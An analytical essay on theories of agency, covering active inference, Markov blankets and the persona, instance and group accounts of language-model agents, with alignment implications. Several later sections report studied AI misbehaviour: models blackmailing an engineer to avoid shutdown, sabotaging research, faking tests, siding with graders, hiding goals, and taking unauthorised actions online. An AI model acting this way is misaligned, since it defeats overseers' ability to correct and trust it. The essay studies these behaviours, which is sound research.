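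To support the definition, Kapelko lists six instrumental goals and assigns each to curiosity, empowerment or both. For example, he puts acquiring resources under empowerment and self-preservation under both. He made these assignments by hand, reports no experiments, and admits that the definition rests on "rather weak formal grounds". The formula's signs are also consistent only if β is negative, because Kapelko says that an agent both minimises this sum and tries to increase its empowerment.

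Even a corrected formula would be hard to use for inner alignment. Calculating the distance requires knowing the system's objective, which is what researchers are trying to discover. The measure could also miss dangerous systems. A drone that had learned to land on red things, and placed no value on gaining information or control, might be far from Kapelko's ideal and still be able to plan a landing on a red picnic blanket.

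### Alignment as setting what a system expects

If an agent is a predictor that acts, giving it values means choosing which observations it should expect. Da Costa and colleagues call active inference a recipe for safe decision-making, partly because users can write an agent's goals explicitly into its model. This is an advantage when people build a small model by hand, but not when the agent learns its model and goals inside a large neural network, because developers then have to find the goal distribution before they can check it.

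When a developer writes an agent's values as probabilities, an outcome with a probability of 0.1 has a surprise of 2.3, and one with a probability of 0.001 has a surprise of 6.9. If the developer tries to forbid an outcome by giving it a probability of zero, its surprise is infinite. Every policy with any risk of that outcome then scores equally badly, so the agent has no reason to prefer a tiny risk to a large one.

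Developers must also align an active-inference agent's curiosity. A utility maximiser explores when that serves its goals, but an active-inference agent will accept a worse outcome to get information it can't use. This might be welcome in a laboratory, but an agent running a power station should not switch off a pump to find out what happens. Developers could strengthen the agent's other preferences until they outweigh its curiosity, or adopt Wilson and colleagues' proposal to reward the agent only for information about things it already has preferences about.

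Because the goal distribution covers observations, an agent can satisfy it by changing what it observes. If its goal is a thermometer reading of 20 degrees, it can heat the room or hold the thermometer near a lamp. The agent that put a bucket over its head to avoid seeing dry tomatoes made the same kind of mistake. Da Costa and colleagues also define preferences over states of the world, which removes the incentive to use the lamp as long as the agent understands that it warms the thermometer and not the room. But the agent still judges the room's temperature by its own beliefs, so if its world model is faulty, it could be satisfied while the room is still cold.

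An agent could also remove the mismatch by giving up the goal. Van de Cruys and colleagues describe a child who sees herself as a maths prodigy, discovers that she isn't, and lowers her expectations. That is healthy in a child, but an AI system that expected its users to be safe, and kept seeing them come to harm, should not lower that expectation. If an AI's values were predictions of this kind, developers would have to protect them from ordinary evidence while still being able to correct them.

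## The free energy principle and the boundary of an agent

Active inference is a model of how a system with beliefs and preferences chooses what to do. Friston also defends the much more general *free energy principle*, according to which anything that persists and has a boundary, whether or not it makes choices, can be described as if it were minimising its free energy.

The two claims need different kinds of support. The proposal that rats explore mazes by minimising expected free energy can be tested against the rats' choices, but the principle itself can't be tested this way. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) explains that many theories in biology are about what things must do in order to exist, while the principle is about what things must do if they exist. The paper calls the principle almost tautological and compares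 it to the principle of least action in physics, which doesn't explain how to throw a ball. The free energy principle yields a falsifiable theory only when someone commits to a specific model of a specific system. Success in modelling rats is therefore evidence for that model, but tells us little about the principle.

### Inside, outside and the blanket between them

The boundary is a statistical one called a *Markov blanket*, an idea that *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) traces to Judea Pearl's work on networks of variables. The blanket of a variable consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. Suppose rain makes a road wet, and wet roads and speeding both cause accidents. The blanket of "the road is wet" is rain, accidents and speeding. Someone who knows all three can ignore everything else in the network when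 estimating whether the road is wet.

Friston applies the idea to things that sense and act. He divides the blanket into sensory and active states, and the main influences run in a loop:

external → sensory → internal → active → external

The table applies this to a bacterium and lists which states can directly change which.

| States | In a bacterium | What can change them directly |
|---|---|---|
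| External (η) | Sugar in the water | External, sensory and active states |
| Sensory (s) | Receptors on its surface | External, sensory and active states |
| Active (a) | The tails that propel it | Sensory, active and internal states |
| Internal (μ) | The chemistry inside it | Sensory, active and internal states |

Internal and external states never affect each other directly. If the blanket b, made up of s and a, separates them completely, then

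p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) × p(η | b)

Someone who already knew the state of the receptors and tails would then learn nothing more about the sugar outside by examining the chemistry inside.

### Friston's argument

Simplified, the argument in Friston, Da Costa and colleagues' paper has six steps.

1. The world changes through a mixture of lawful motion and random jolts.
2. The thing in question persists. Over the period of interest it keeps returning to a characteristic set of states, so there is a fixed probability of finding it in each one.
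3. Since the jolts keep pushing it away from its usual states, something must push it back. Part of its average motion therefore leads towards more probable, less surprising states, and the rest circulates among the states.
4. A Markov blanket separates its internal states from the external ones.
5. For each sensory state there is a most likely internal state, and also a probability distribution over external states. We can pair the two and treat the internal state as encoding that distribution, which makes it a belief about the outside.
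6. This belief is exactly right by definition, so free energy equals surprise. When internal and active states move towards less surprising states, they also move towards lower free energy.

The thing's internal states then appear to infer what is happening outside it, and its active states appear to keep its sensations within their usual range.

The fifth step stipulates that a system's internal states encode beliefs about what is outside it. Suppose that when a stone's surface is at 20°C, the air is on average at 19°C and the stone's core is most likely at 18°C. By this step, a core temperature of 18°C encodes the belief that the air is at about 19°C. The two temperatures are related because the stone exchanges heat with the air, and an observer has to interpret one as a belief about the other.

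In engineering, a program that minimises free energy starts with a poor belief and improves it, but here the belief is perfect from the start. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues point out this difference and ask whether the talk of inference is "just teleological window-dressing". They answer that the thing's most likely path is the same as the path of a Bayesian filter, a standard algorithm for tracking a changing quantity. That is a stronger result than a loose analogy, but the thing could follow this path without doing the filter's calculations, just as a falling ball follows the solution to an equation without solving it.

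### Stones and pendulums

If the argument works for bacteria, it is hard to keep it from applying to much else. *How Stress Can Change Our Deepest Preferences* lists thermostats, viruses and whole civilisations as systems that minimise free energy. Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, apply the approach to everything "from rocks to rockstars". The simpler version of the theory does require a thing to have more internal states and more active states than sensory ones, but this is a condition on complexity and is unrelated to purposes.

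Two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam can synchronize. If we treat the beam as the blanket, we could read the left pendulum's swing as a belief about the right one, or the right pendulum's swing as a belief about the left one, because the labels "internal" and "external" are interchangeable in the mathematics. The AI safety writer Roman Leventov accepts this consequence in *Properties of current AIs and some predictions of the evolution of AI*. If an organism is an agent, he writes, its environment is also an agent, whose environment is the organism. By this reasoning, a heated room is an agent whose environment is its thermostat.

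In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston explains the phrase with an analogy. An astronomer can describe the moon's motion exactly by treating it as a plain sphere, though anyone who wants to land there needs to know about the craters. Friston argues that inference can likewise be an exact description of the activity of large groups of neurons. The analogy defends the description's accuracy, but accuracy isn't enough to pick out agents. Stones and pendulums, like Dennett's lectern, are easy to predict without mentioning desires.

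### Models that reach into the future

Friston has since agreed that agency requires more than minimising free energy. In *Carving teleology at its joints*, Beni and Friston (2024) distinguish agents from other things by *temporal depth*, which is how far a system's model extends beyond the present, and especially whether it covers what would happen if the system acted differently.

Their example is a cup of tea, which cools towards the temperature of the room. How fast it cools depends only on how much warmer than the room it is now, though one can call reaching room temperature a goal. A person who wants to drink the tea predicts that it will burn her tongue, so she may add cold milk or take a small sip to find out how hot it is. The tea minimises variational free energy in the moment, while the person also minimises expected free energy over the actions open to her, which is why, on this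 view, "you and I can have 'goals', but the weather cannot".

Beni and Friston connect this with a classification in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022). The actions of "strange" things do not directly affect their internal states. These things have to infer what they are doing from what they sense, so their models include their own actions as causes.

Temporal depth sorts the six test cases much better than the blanket does. The thermostat only reacts, and Beni and Friston deny advanced agency to a single cell, which excludes the bacterium. A chess engine that looks ahead has temporal depth within the game. A bare language model has no actions whose consequences it could predict, but a model in an agent loop may work out what a command will do before running it. A group of models qualifies as an agent only if the group as a whole plans, for example through a coordinator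 that compares possible divisions of the work.

The main difficulty is deciding whether a system really has this depth. Beni and Friston show how someone could describe natural selection as if it anticipated which genes would do well. They reject the description because selection works on organisms that already exist, while a planner compares futures that it has only modelled. This is a real difference in mechanism, but an "as if" description doesn't reveal mechanisms. *Refinement of active inference agency ontology* quotes a division that does depend on mechanism, between systems that select actions from a table and systems that plan from predicted consequences. To apply it, researchers have to look inside the system, as realists about goals do. If they find a planner there, they can call it an agent without using the free energy principle.

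### Whether the boundary is real

Even if the principle can't define agency, it might show where an agent ends and its surroundings begin. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that the literature confuses two kinds of Markov blanket. A *Pearl blanket* is part of a modeller's graph and shows which variables she can ignore. A *Friston blanket* is supposed to be a real boundary between an agent and its environment. Baltieri (2021), a co-author of the paper, describes the first use as instrumental and the second as seemingly realist.

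The difference matters because a blanket can change when the graph does, even if nothing in the world has changed. In the wet road example, suppose the modeller decides that wet roads cause accidents only through puddles, and adds puddles to the graph. Accidents and speeding then drop out of the road's blanket, and puddles take their place.

Bruineberg and colleagues also distinguish inference *with* a model from inference *within* a model. A biologist who uses a blanket to predict a bacterium is inferring with a model. The bacterium would be inferring within a model if it had to infer the world from behind its blanket, and only then would the blanket mark the limits of what the bacterium has access to. They argue that this stronger claim needs further philosophical premises, which the success of the mathematics can't establish.

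The journal published replies alongside the paper. Kiefer and Hohwy defend a realist reading in *Bayesian realism and structural representation*. In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) accept the warning but think the distinction is too sharp, and propose a continuum from useful tool to real boundary. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) goes further than Bruineberg and colleagues by arguing that Friston blankets would not achieve what supporters want even if we accepted them.

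A continuum seems right to me​asure boundaries by, since some of them survive almost any choice of variables.

A cell membrane physically keeps molecules in or out, so most sensible models of a cell will put a boundary there, but the evidence for that boundary comes from the membrane's chemistry. Beni and Friston themselves warn against treating features of these models as literal features of the systems they describe.

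### How few systems meet the conditions

The mathematics has critics too. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) tested the principle's assumptions on the simplest suitable systems, in which the parts influence one another weakly and in proportion to their states. They found that the required conditions held only in a very narrow range of cases, where the influences between agent and environment were fully symmetrical. Living things rarely have this symmetry, so a stone exchanging heat with still air may fit the conditions better than a bacterium.

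One reason is that a causal boundary need not be a statistical one. Suppose the bacterium's receptors register the current sugar level, while its internal chemistry still reflects their reading from a second ago. Someone who knows both can tell whether the sugar is increasing, which the receptors alone would not show. The chemistry therefore carries information about the outside that the blanket's present state lacks, even though every outside influence had to pass through the blanket.

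Aguilera and colleagues also object that the principle describes average motion, which may be a poor guide to what a particular system does. In one of their examples, a system spirals towards a point, but the average motion calculated for each state of the blanket leads away from it. They compare this to saying that organisms on average maximise the number of genes they pass on, which hardly helps predict what one animal will do next. In the systems they studied, the approximation was valid only if there was no noise and the agent observed its environment without affecting it, which would exclude anything we would normally call an agent.

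Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, replies that these derivations are largely correct but do not defeat the principle. He agrees that the usual version is inappropriate for certain simple systems, and conjectures that a version about whole paths through time, instead of states at one moment, would restore the principle's explanatory power. This version answers the problem with the bacterium's memory, because an observer who knew the full history of the receptors would already know whether the sugar was increasing, and the chemistry would add nothing. It is less clear whether this version answers the objection about averages, since the most likely path of a noisy system may also differ considerably from the path it takes.

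### Whether self-preservation follows

Supporters sometimes describe the principle in terms that suggest a drive to survive. Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, for example, define intelligence as the capacity of systems to generate evidence for their own existence. If this meant that every intelligent system tries to keep existing, it would matter to anyone who plans to switch an AI off.

The principle doesn't support that conclusion, because it assumes persistence. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) says the theory takes it "as an axiom" that the system has a steady state, then studies how the system must behave in that state. The argument doesn't show that a given system will persist or act to ensure that it does.

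The steady state can also include being off. Suppose staff switch an office computer off for eight hours every night. The probability of finding it off at a random time is one third, so being off has a surprise of −ln(1/3), or 1.10, compared with 0.41 for being on. Both are among its characteristic states, and resisting the nightly shutdown would be a departure from its usual pattern.

An active-inference agent that plans might resist being switched off if its goal distribution favoured observations it could get only while running. A delivery drone that strongly expects to see satisfied customers has a reason to stay on, just as a utility maximiser with the same goal would. But that reason comes from the drone's goals and its ability to plan. Designers could instead make shutting down when told to highly probable in the goal distribution, though they would still have to check that the drone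 had no incentive to bring about or prevent the order. Whether living things get their purposes from maintaining themselves is a separate question.

### Alignment between nested systems

If agents exist at every scale, an AI system consists of smaller agents and belongs to larger ones, and aligning it means getting the levels to work together. Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, many of them at the company VERSES, expect the most advanced AI to be a network of people and devices instead of a single machine. They point to schools of fish, which can sense differences in light across a much larger area than any one fish can. In this network, each member would hold explicit beliefs, including preferences, and members would share parts of their world models so that they could understand one another. The LessWrong entry *Free energy principle* presents such networks as both a possible solution to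 alignment and a different way to think about the problem.

Three of Aguilera's co-authors, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, also helped write this white paper. This isn't a contradiction, because one can build agents that use active inference without believing the principle holds for everything.

Leventov welcomes the principle's breadth. He counts a series of language models, from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, as an agent, and all the copies of one network running in parallel as a single agent. Since nearly everything qualifies, he thinks researchers can stop arguing about what counts as an agent and study how competent, flexible or open to persuasion a system is. They would use experiments to find out which description best helps them predict and control it.

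Leventov also argues that the right design and environment could keep agents from developing hidden goals. Suppose engineers build agents that store their beliefs explicitly, and place them in an ecosystem where success depends only on explicit beliefs and on passing them on usefully. If keeping other beliefs also takes energy, nothing pushes the agents to develop hidden ones. Since active inference treats goals as a kind of belief, the agents would have no hidden goals either. He adds that agents might still collude if the ecosystem were not a stable equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing its behaviour alone, and he leaves open whether a stable ecosystem of this kind is possible.

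The argument depends on both conditions, and current language models meet neither. Anthropic's monitoring showed that their written reasoning can leave out what they represent internally. Outside a designed ecosystem, an agent can also benefit from concealing information, as people do when they negotiate a price.

Agreement between agents is not always good for people. The agents in the Hugging Face break-in were well aligned with one another, and an efficient system for sharing beliefs could have spread their goal even faster.

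### Aligning beliefs instead of goals

Some supporters go further and suggest that people and AI systems with the same beliefs would not need separately specified goals. If both understood the world the same way and reasoned by the same principles, they would arrive at the same plans.

Two chess players can agree about everything on the board and still want opposite results. A supporter could reply that in active inference a preference is also a belief, so the players do not share all their beliefs. But someone still has to decide which preferences the AI should have, which is the problem of specifying goals. Even identical preferences may not prevent conflict. If there is one glass of water and two thirsty people each expect "I will drink the water", their shared belief brings them into conflict.

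In *Value Cores for Inner and Outer Alignment* (2022), Adam Safron and colleagues suggest more specifically where the preferences would come from. Active-inference agents could form a personality by repeatedly choosing policies and learning preferences, using a model that covers both themselves and the world. In related work they emphasise social and emotional learning. An agent would acquire its values somewhat as a child does, through relationships in which other people's feelings matter to it. Developers would not have to write the values down, but they would have to make sure that the agent came to care about those feelings, because an agent that only learned to predict them could use that knowledge to manipulate people.

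*A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (2025) proposes that language models express an agent's beliefs and goals in ordinary language, so that people can read and correct them. It also proposes combining specialised agents into larger ones separated by Markov blankets. Reading the text helps only if it determines what the agent does, because a model that writes down one goal and acts on another would pass inspection. Developers would also have to enforce the blankets by blocking other channels between agents, such as shared files.

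*On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) questions the whole approach. It argues that an objective of this kind truly governs an agent only if the agent's physical processes directly carry out its thinking, so that the software cannot exist apart from its hardware. Ordinary AI systems do not meet this condition, because engineers can copy them from one machine to another. If the argument is right, these systems could only simulate an agent with such values. A simulation that reliably acted on those values might still be good enough for safety.

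None of these proposals has yet passed a test on a capable AI system. The ecosystem paper describes itself as a vision, Leventov's argument is an essay, and the language-based framework is a design. The closest experiment is Wilson's maze, in which researchers gave a single small agent its preferences in advance. The agent didn't have to learn values, share beliefs or belong to a larger agent. Researchers could run a modest test of Leventov's argument by letting several agents with explicit beliefs trade with one another, making it profitable for some of them to hide what they want, and seeing whether they find ways to do so.

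## What the agent is when a language model acts

A bare language model learns only to predict the next piece of text, yet systems built on such models carry out tasks that take many hours. This is partly because a lot of writing is about people trying to do something. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job. A bare version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the story by having David give her a lukewarm reference. To predict this, the model needed some representation of what David wanted and what Linda didn't know.

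The agent loop turns a language model's predictions into actions. In a log of an engineer repairing a server, a likely next line is a command that would help with the repair. When the model predicts such a command, software runs it and adds the result to the log, so the next prediction takes that result into account. This explains how a predictor can get things done, but not which part of the system is the agent.

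### Four candidates

Suppose a company uses three copies of a model to rebuild its billing software. The *network* is the set of trained weights, which is also answering questions from thousands of other users at the same time. The *persona* is the character the network presents, such as Claude, and it appears in all three copies and in the other users' chats. An *instance* is one copy running in its own agent loop, with its own instructions, files and record of what it has done. The *group* is the three instances and the messages they exchange.

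The goal of finishing the billing software belongs to the instances, or to the group if they have divided the work so that none of them has the whole job. It doesn't belong to the network, which is also helping someone else with a poem, or to the persona in general, which would have worked just as willingly on something else. But if one instance could meet the deadline by faking its test results, whether it does so probably depends on a disposition that all three instances share and that would show up in other tasks too. That suggests the disposition belongs to the persona or the network.

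The intentional stance lets an observer treat all four as agents at once, but a developer who wants to prevent the cheating still has to know what to change.

### Prediction without action

Some theorists of active inference doubt that training on text can produce an agent. In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues compare language models with the predictive models in living brains. An organism's model has to capture and control what the organism senses as a result of its actions, and the organism keeps testing the model against the world by acting. They argue that genuine understanding requires this testing, which passive training on text doesn't provide.

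A follow-up paper, *Shared worlds, shared minds* (Pezzulo, Parr and Friston, 2025), adds that models trained this way cannot choose what to read or ignore, and have no intentions. It asks whether an AI can learn how to make a chair from a book about carpentry. An animal also senses the state of its own body, and so learns what is good or bad for it.

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, think the difference is mostly one of degree. They treat the training text as a language model's sensations and its output as its actions. The output changes the world because people publish it, carry out its plans, feed it into other software and pick up ideas from it, but the model lacks a fast way to perceive these changes. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit told Filan that when he moves his hand, what he sees changes immediately. At the time of the paper, developers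 trained a new generation of models only about once a year, and little of what one generation had caused reached the next.

The comparison may also explain why language models state falsehoods so confidently. Kulveit and colleagues imagine someone whose only sensation is overhearing conversations. Every few minutes, the conversation switches to different speakers in a different year. A remark about drawing a sword might come from a medieval history, a fantasy tale or a video game, and the invented worlds would seem as real to this listener as the actual one.

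Pezzulo's objection is strongest against bare language models, whose training is passive. It is weaker against models that developers have since trained by reinforcement learning to use tools, because these models act, observe the results and improve. Pezzulo and colleagues also accept that a system with enough varied data might form good internal representations without acting. Understanding may also be the wrong test for safety, since a coding agent can delete a database whether or not it understands what a database is.

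### Closing the loop from action to perception

Kulveit and colleagues foresaw three ways in which a model's actions could come back to it through training, each tighter than the last:

- developers train a new model on web pages that earlier models wrote;
- they train it on its predecessor's conversations with users;
- they update a model continuously on its own outputs and users' replies.

In an agent loop, an instance of the model runs a command and reads the result within seconds, so it perceives the effects of its action. The network learns nothing from those effects, because its weights don't change during the task.

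One prediction was that tighter loops would make models more aware of themselves. Someone who could see only the feeds from dozens of security cameras might find herself by her hair colour, but waving a hand would work better. Models have since become good at recognising their situation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) translated the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.6 into ordinary language and found cases where the model believed it was in a test but didn't say so. This fits the prediction, although the model could also have learned about tests by reading about them.

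The other prediction was that models would learn to change the world to match their expectations, even if nobody intended to make them more like agents. This seems too strong for the first of the three routes. Suppose people use a certain phrase in 10% of articles and a model uses it in 20%. If the model writes half of next year's articles, 15% of them will contain the phrase, and a new model trained on them will use it in about 15% of its own. The articles have become more like the old model's output, but neither model learned to cause this, because ordinary training rewards a model for predicting the articles it receives, not for making them more predictable.

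A model could learn to steer the world if its training rewarded the effects of its earlier outputs, as reinforcement learning does. The third route might work this way if users' replies served as a reward. But the model would then learn to bring about whatever earned the reward, which might have nothing to do with accurate prediction.

Another question is what would serve as a language model's goals. Animals act to fulfil inborn expectations, such as a certain body temperature, but a language model has no body to maintain. The nearest equivalent may be its expectations about its own persona. If it firmly expects the persona to be honest, it will write honest answers, which fulfil that expectation.

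### Simulators, roles and a condensate of culture

In 2022, a writer known as janus set out the *simulator* view, which holds that the network is not itself an agent but can produce agents. As Kulveit and colleagues summarise it, a model that learns to continue human text learns to simulate the processes that generated the text, and so indirectly the world. They cite evidence that language models develop internal world models and can continue many kinds of abstract sequence.

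Even a finished assistant can behave like a simulator outside a chat. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without formatting it as a user message, the model continued as if the request were a line in a programmer's notebook file. It filled in the technical details at the end of the file and wrote no poem.

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued in *Nature* in 2023 that we can understand what language models do as role play. *Agentic AI is myth set in motion* (Farrell, 2026) describes them as arguing that the training text supplies a model with standard characters and stock situations. Marks and colleagues collect examples that seem to fit this account. One Claude model, in charge of a vending machine business, told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. When the researchers began Claude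 Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, it named making paperclips as the goal, a common obsession of AIs in stories about AI takeover. It is hard to see what in its training would have rewarded an interest in paperclips.

Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi developed the idea in an essay for the *Economist* in October 2026. They compare modern AI to the songs of Homer, drawing on Albert Lord's study of illiterate Yugoslav bards. The bards learned names, conventions and standard scenes, and composed each performance from these rather than memorising epics of many thousands of lines. Farrell and Shalizi think a language model similarly holds a summary of written culture, and that the software of an agent loop lets the summary act. The model can send a combination of mathematical ideas to a proof checker, or a series of hacking tricks to a target, and work the result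 into the next part of its narrative. Farrell calls such a system a condensate of human culture, and denies that it is becoming an individual intelligence.

Farrell's argument explains well where a model's competence comes from, but it doesn't show that the running system has no goals, since people also get many of their ambitions from their culture. The system he describes issues commands, reads the results and adjusts, which is enough for agency on several accounts. His argument is more effective against the assumption that a single mind with a single set of aims must produce everything a network writes.

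### Selecting a persona

Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, claim that a network first learns to simulate many personas from its training text. Further training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and this is the character users mostly interact with. On their view, each answer in the further training is evidence about who the Assistant is, so the network becomes more likely to portray the sort of character who would give that answer.

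The best evidence comes from surprising effects of training. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code for ordinary requests, it also began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world, but the same training didn't have this effect when the requests asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare this with children, who may learn to be bullies if adults praise them for bullying, but not if the praise is for playing a bully in a school play.

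A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the network initially assigns a 99% probability to the Assistant being helpful and 1% to its being malicious. A malicious character would slip insecure code into an answer half the time, and a helpful one would do so by mistake 1% of the time. By Bayes's rule, one example of insecure code raises the probability of malice from 1% to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would be about equally likely to write it, so the examples would leave the probability at about 1%. Real training also changes a network in other ways, and Marks and colleagues think the strict version of this account is too strong.

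There is also evidence from inside networks. In GPT-4o, researchers found an internal feature that strongly controls this kind of misalignment and also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Another study found a direction in networks' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. This direction existed before the networks were trained as assistants, when it seemed to represent helpful, professional people.

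Some behaviour fits the persona model badly. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its reasoning, told the user it was incorrect, then apologised and said it was true. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was trying to portray a consistent character and failing, like an actor with contradictory stage directions. This may be right, but the same explanation could cover almost any strange behaviour. If human-like behaviour supports the persona model and strange behaviour is put down to bad acting, only strange behaviour that consistently serves some purpose of its own could count against the persona model.

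### Whether anything stands behind the persona

Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the network is a *shoggoth*, an alien creature with its own aims that wears the persona as a mask and could take it off. At the other, it resembles an operating system that runs the persona and has no aims of its own.

In between, the network might have a simple mechanism for switching personas. Suppose developers train a model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to portray Alice, who knows the results and lies about them. Or it could usually portray Alice but switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever someone mentions those Olympics. Bob then answers truthfully and Alice is never asked, so an auditor who looked only for a dishonest character would find none, even though the system as a whole deceives the user.

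One experiment shows that training a language model as an assistant also affects what it writes in the user's turn. The researchers wrote a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between two tasks: a probability exercise, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes, and a plan to poison a city's water, which it strongly dislikes. They then had the network complete the user's sentence about how the coin had landed. It chose the side that led to the exercise 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. The preference held across many variants, while the bare model typically gave each side about 50%.

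This is evidence that the finished network is not purely a predictor. But the preferences are the ones the Assistant expresses, so this is not evidence of a shoggoth. These preferences may have spread to other characters, or the network may have learned to predict stories that go the way the Assistant would like.

Marks and colleagues expect training to reuse personas, because a network that can already simulate many people with goals has a ready-made way to pursue goals. But networks have learned superhuman chess by reinforcement learning from scratch, without any personas to draw on. More reinforcement learning therefore gives a network more opportunity to develop aims that belong to no persona. Reinforcement learning grew substantially during 2025, and Marks and colleagues didn't notice the persona model becoming less useful, though they think it might in future.

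The growing tendency of OpenAI's o3 to side with its grader could come from its persona or from a separate mechanism in the network. Researchers could test this by having the network portray a character who doesn't care about scores. If the network still sided with the grader, the persona would be a poor explanation.

### Whether good character carries over

If the persona governs behaviour, improving its character in one setting should improve its behaviour in others. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Claude models that had behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The models' safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that in an unfamiliar setting the models fell back on what their original training text suggested an AI in a dramatic story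 would do. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation.

The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over dilemmas about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The amounts are in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes.

| Further training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
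| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in very similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The last result is the most important for the persona view. In this training, a user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, so it never practised resisting temptation itself. It still improved as much as it did when trained on 28 times as much text about dilemmas of its own, and it did better on a broader alignment assessment. The quality of the advice was crucial. Without a step that rewrote the answers to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character it wants Claude to have, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

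Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs also helped. In another experiment, it reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning. But the models answered differently when the researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked "what do you think". The networks seem to have learned more about Claude's character than they adopted as their own.

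Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, reports that no Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onward has blackmailed anyone in this test, whereas Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. The result means less for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on similar dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

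Real incidents have since shown the limits of these methods, which Anthropic had used on every model it released from Opus 4.5 onwards. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes security tests in which Claude models broke into real computer systems, and another test in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. Anthropic blamed poor operational security, but also motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that work on Claude's character often affects its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His view carries some weight because he co-wrote the persona model with two others.

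Training methods that fix specific faults can generalize. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods against ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on tests the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the agents worked on one known problem at a time, each with an existing benchmark. A good character would also have to cope with problems nobody had thought to measure.

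### What developers would have to align

If the persona is the agent, alignment means shaping its character. Anthropic already does this as part of its work, and its *Alignment* page says that the team tries to implement "the ideal persona" for Claude. Small details of training then matter because of what they imply about the character. Suppose a company wants its assistant to keep its instructions confidential. If the company trains it to say that it has no instructions, the character may learn to lie. The company could instead train it to say "I can't share them", which is honest and still keeps the instructions confidential.

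If the network is the agent, a good persona may hide other aims, so developers would have to look for them in the network's internal activity. This is becoming more urgent because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. But unwritten reasoning doesn't prove that there is a second agent behind the persona, since a character can also have thoughts it doesn't express.

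If the agent is a single instance, its instructions, history and tools matter as much as its training. The study that located the Assistant inside networks also found that some conversations, such as emotional ones, made models drift away from it and behave less like an assistant. Developers could watch for this drift during a long task and respond by restarting the instance or removing its tools, without retraining the network.

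If the group is the agent, aligning each member may not be enough. Members read one another's messages, so one that has drifted out of character could lead others to do the same, much as a goal passed between agents in the Hugging Face break-in. Members that share a network and a persona may also miss the same problems. Suppose two reviewers each miss 5% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.25% of harmful actions get past both, but if they are copies that make the same mistakes, 5% do.

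A group can also divide a harmful task into steps that look harmless. One instance might collect the names of a company's staff, another write a friendly email about a password change, and a third build a login page. Each could have a good character and no reason to refuse, even though together they have prepared to steal passwords. To catch this, developers would have to test the whole group with the work divided as it will be in use, and let at least one member or person see the entire task.

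## Agents as living systems with purposes of their own

When a language model acts, the network, the persona, the instance and the group can each plausibly be called the agent. On the last of the competing accounts, none of them is an agent, because none of them keeps itself in existence. Defenders of this account hold that a bacterium has purposes because it falls apart if it stops taking in food. Many of these defenders are enactivists, who think that minds arise from the activity by which living things maintain themselves.

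### Three conditions

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) start from an idea that earlier definitions share, that an agent does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in some environment. They turn this idea into three conditions for agency.

- *Individuality*: the system marks itself off from its surroundings.
- *Interactional asymmetry*: the system is an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings.
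- *Normativity*: the system acts according to norms that arise from within it, so it can succeed or fail by its own standard.

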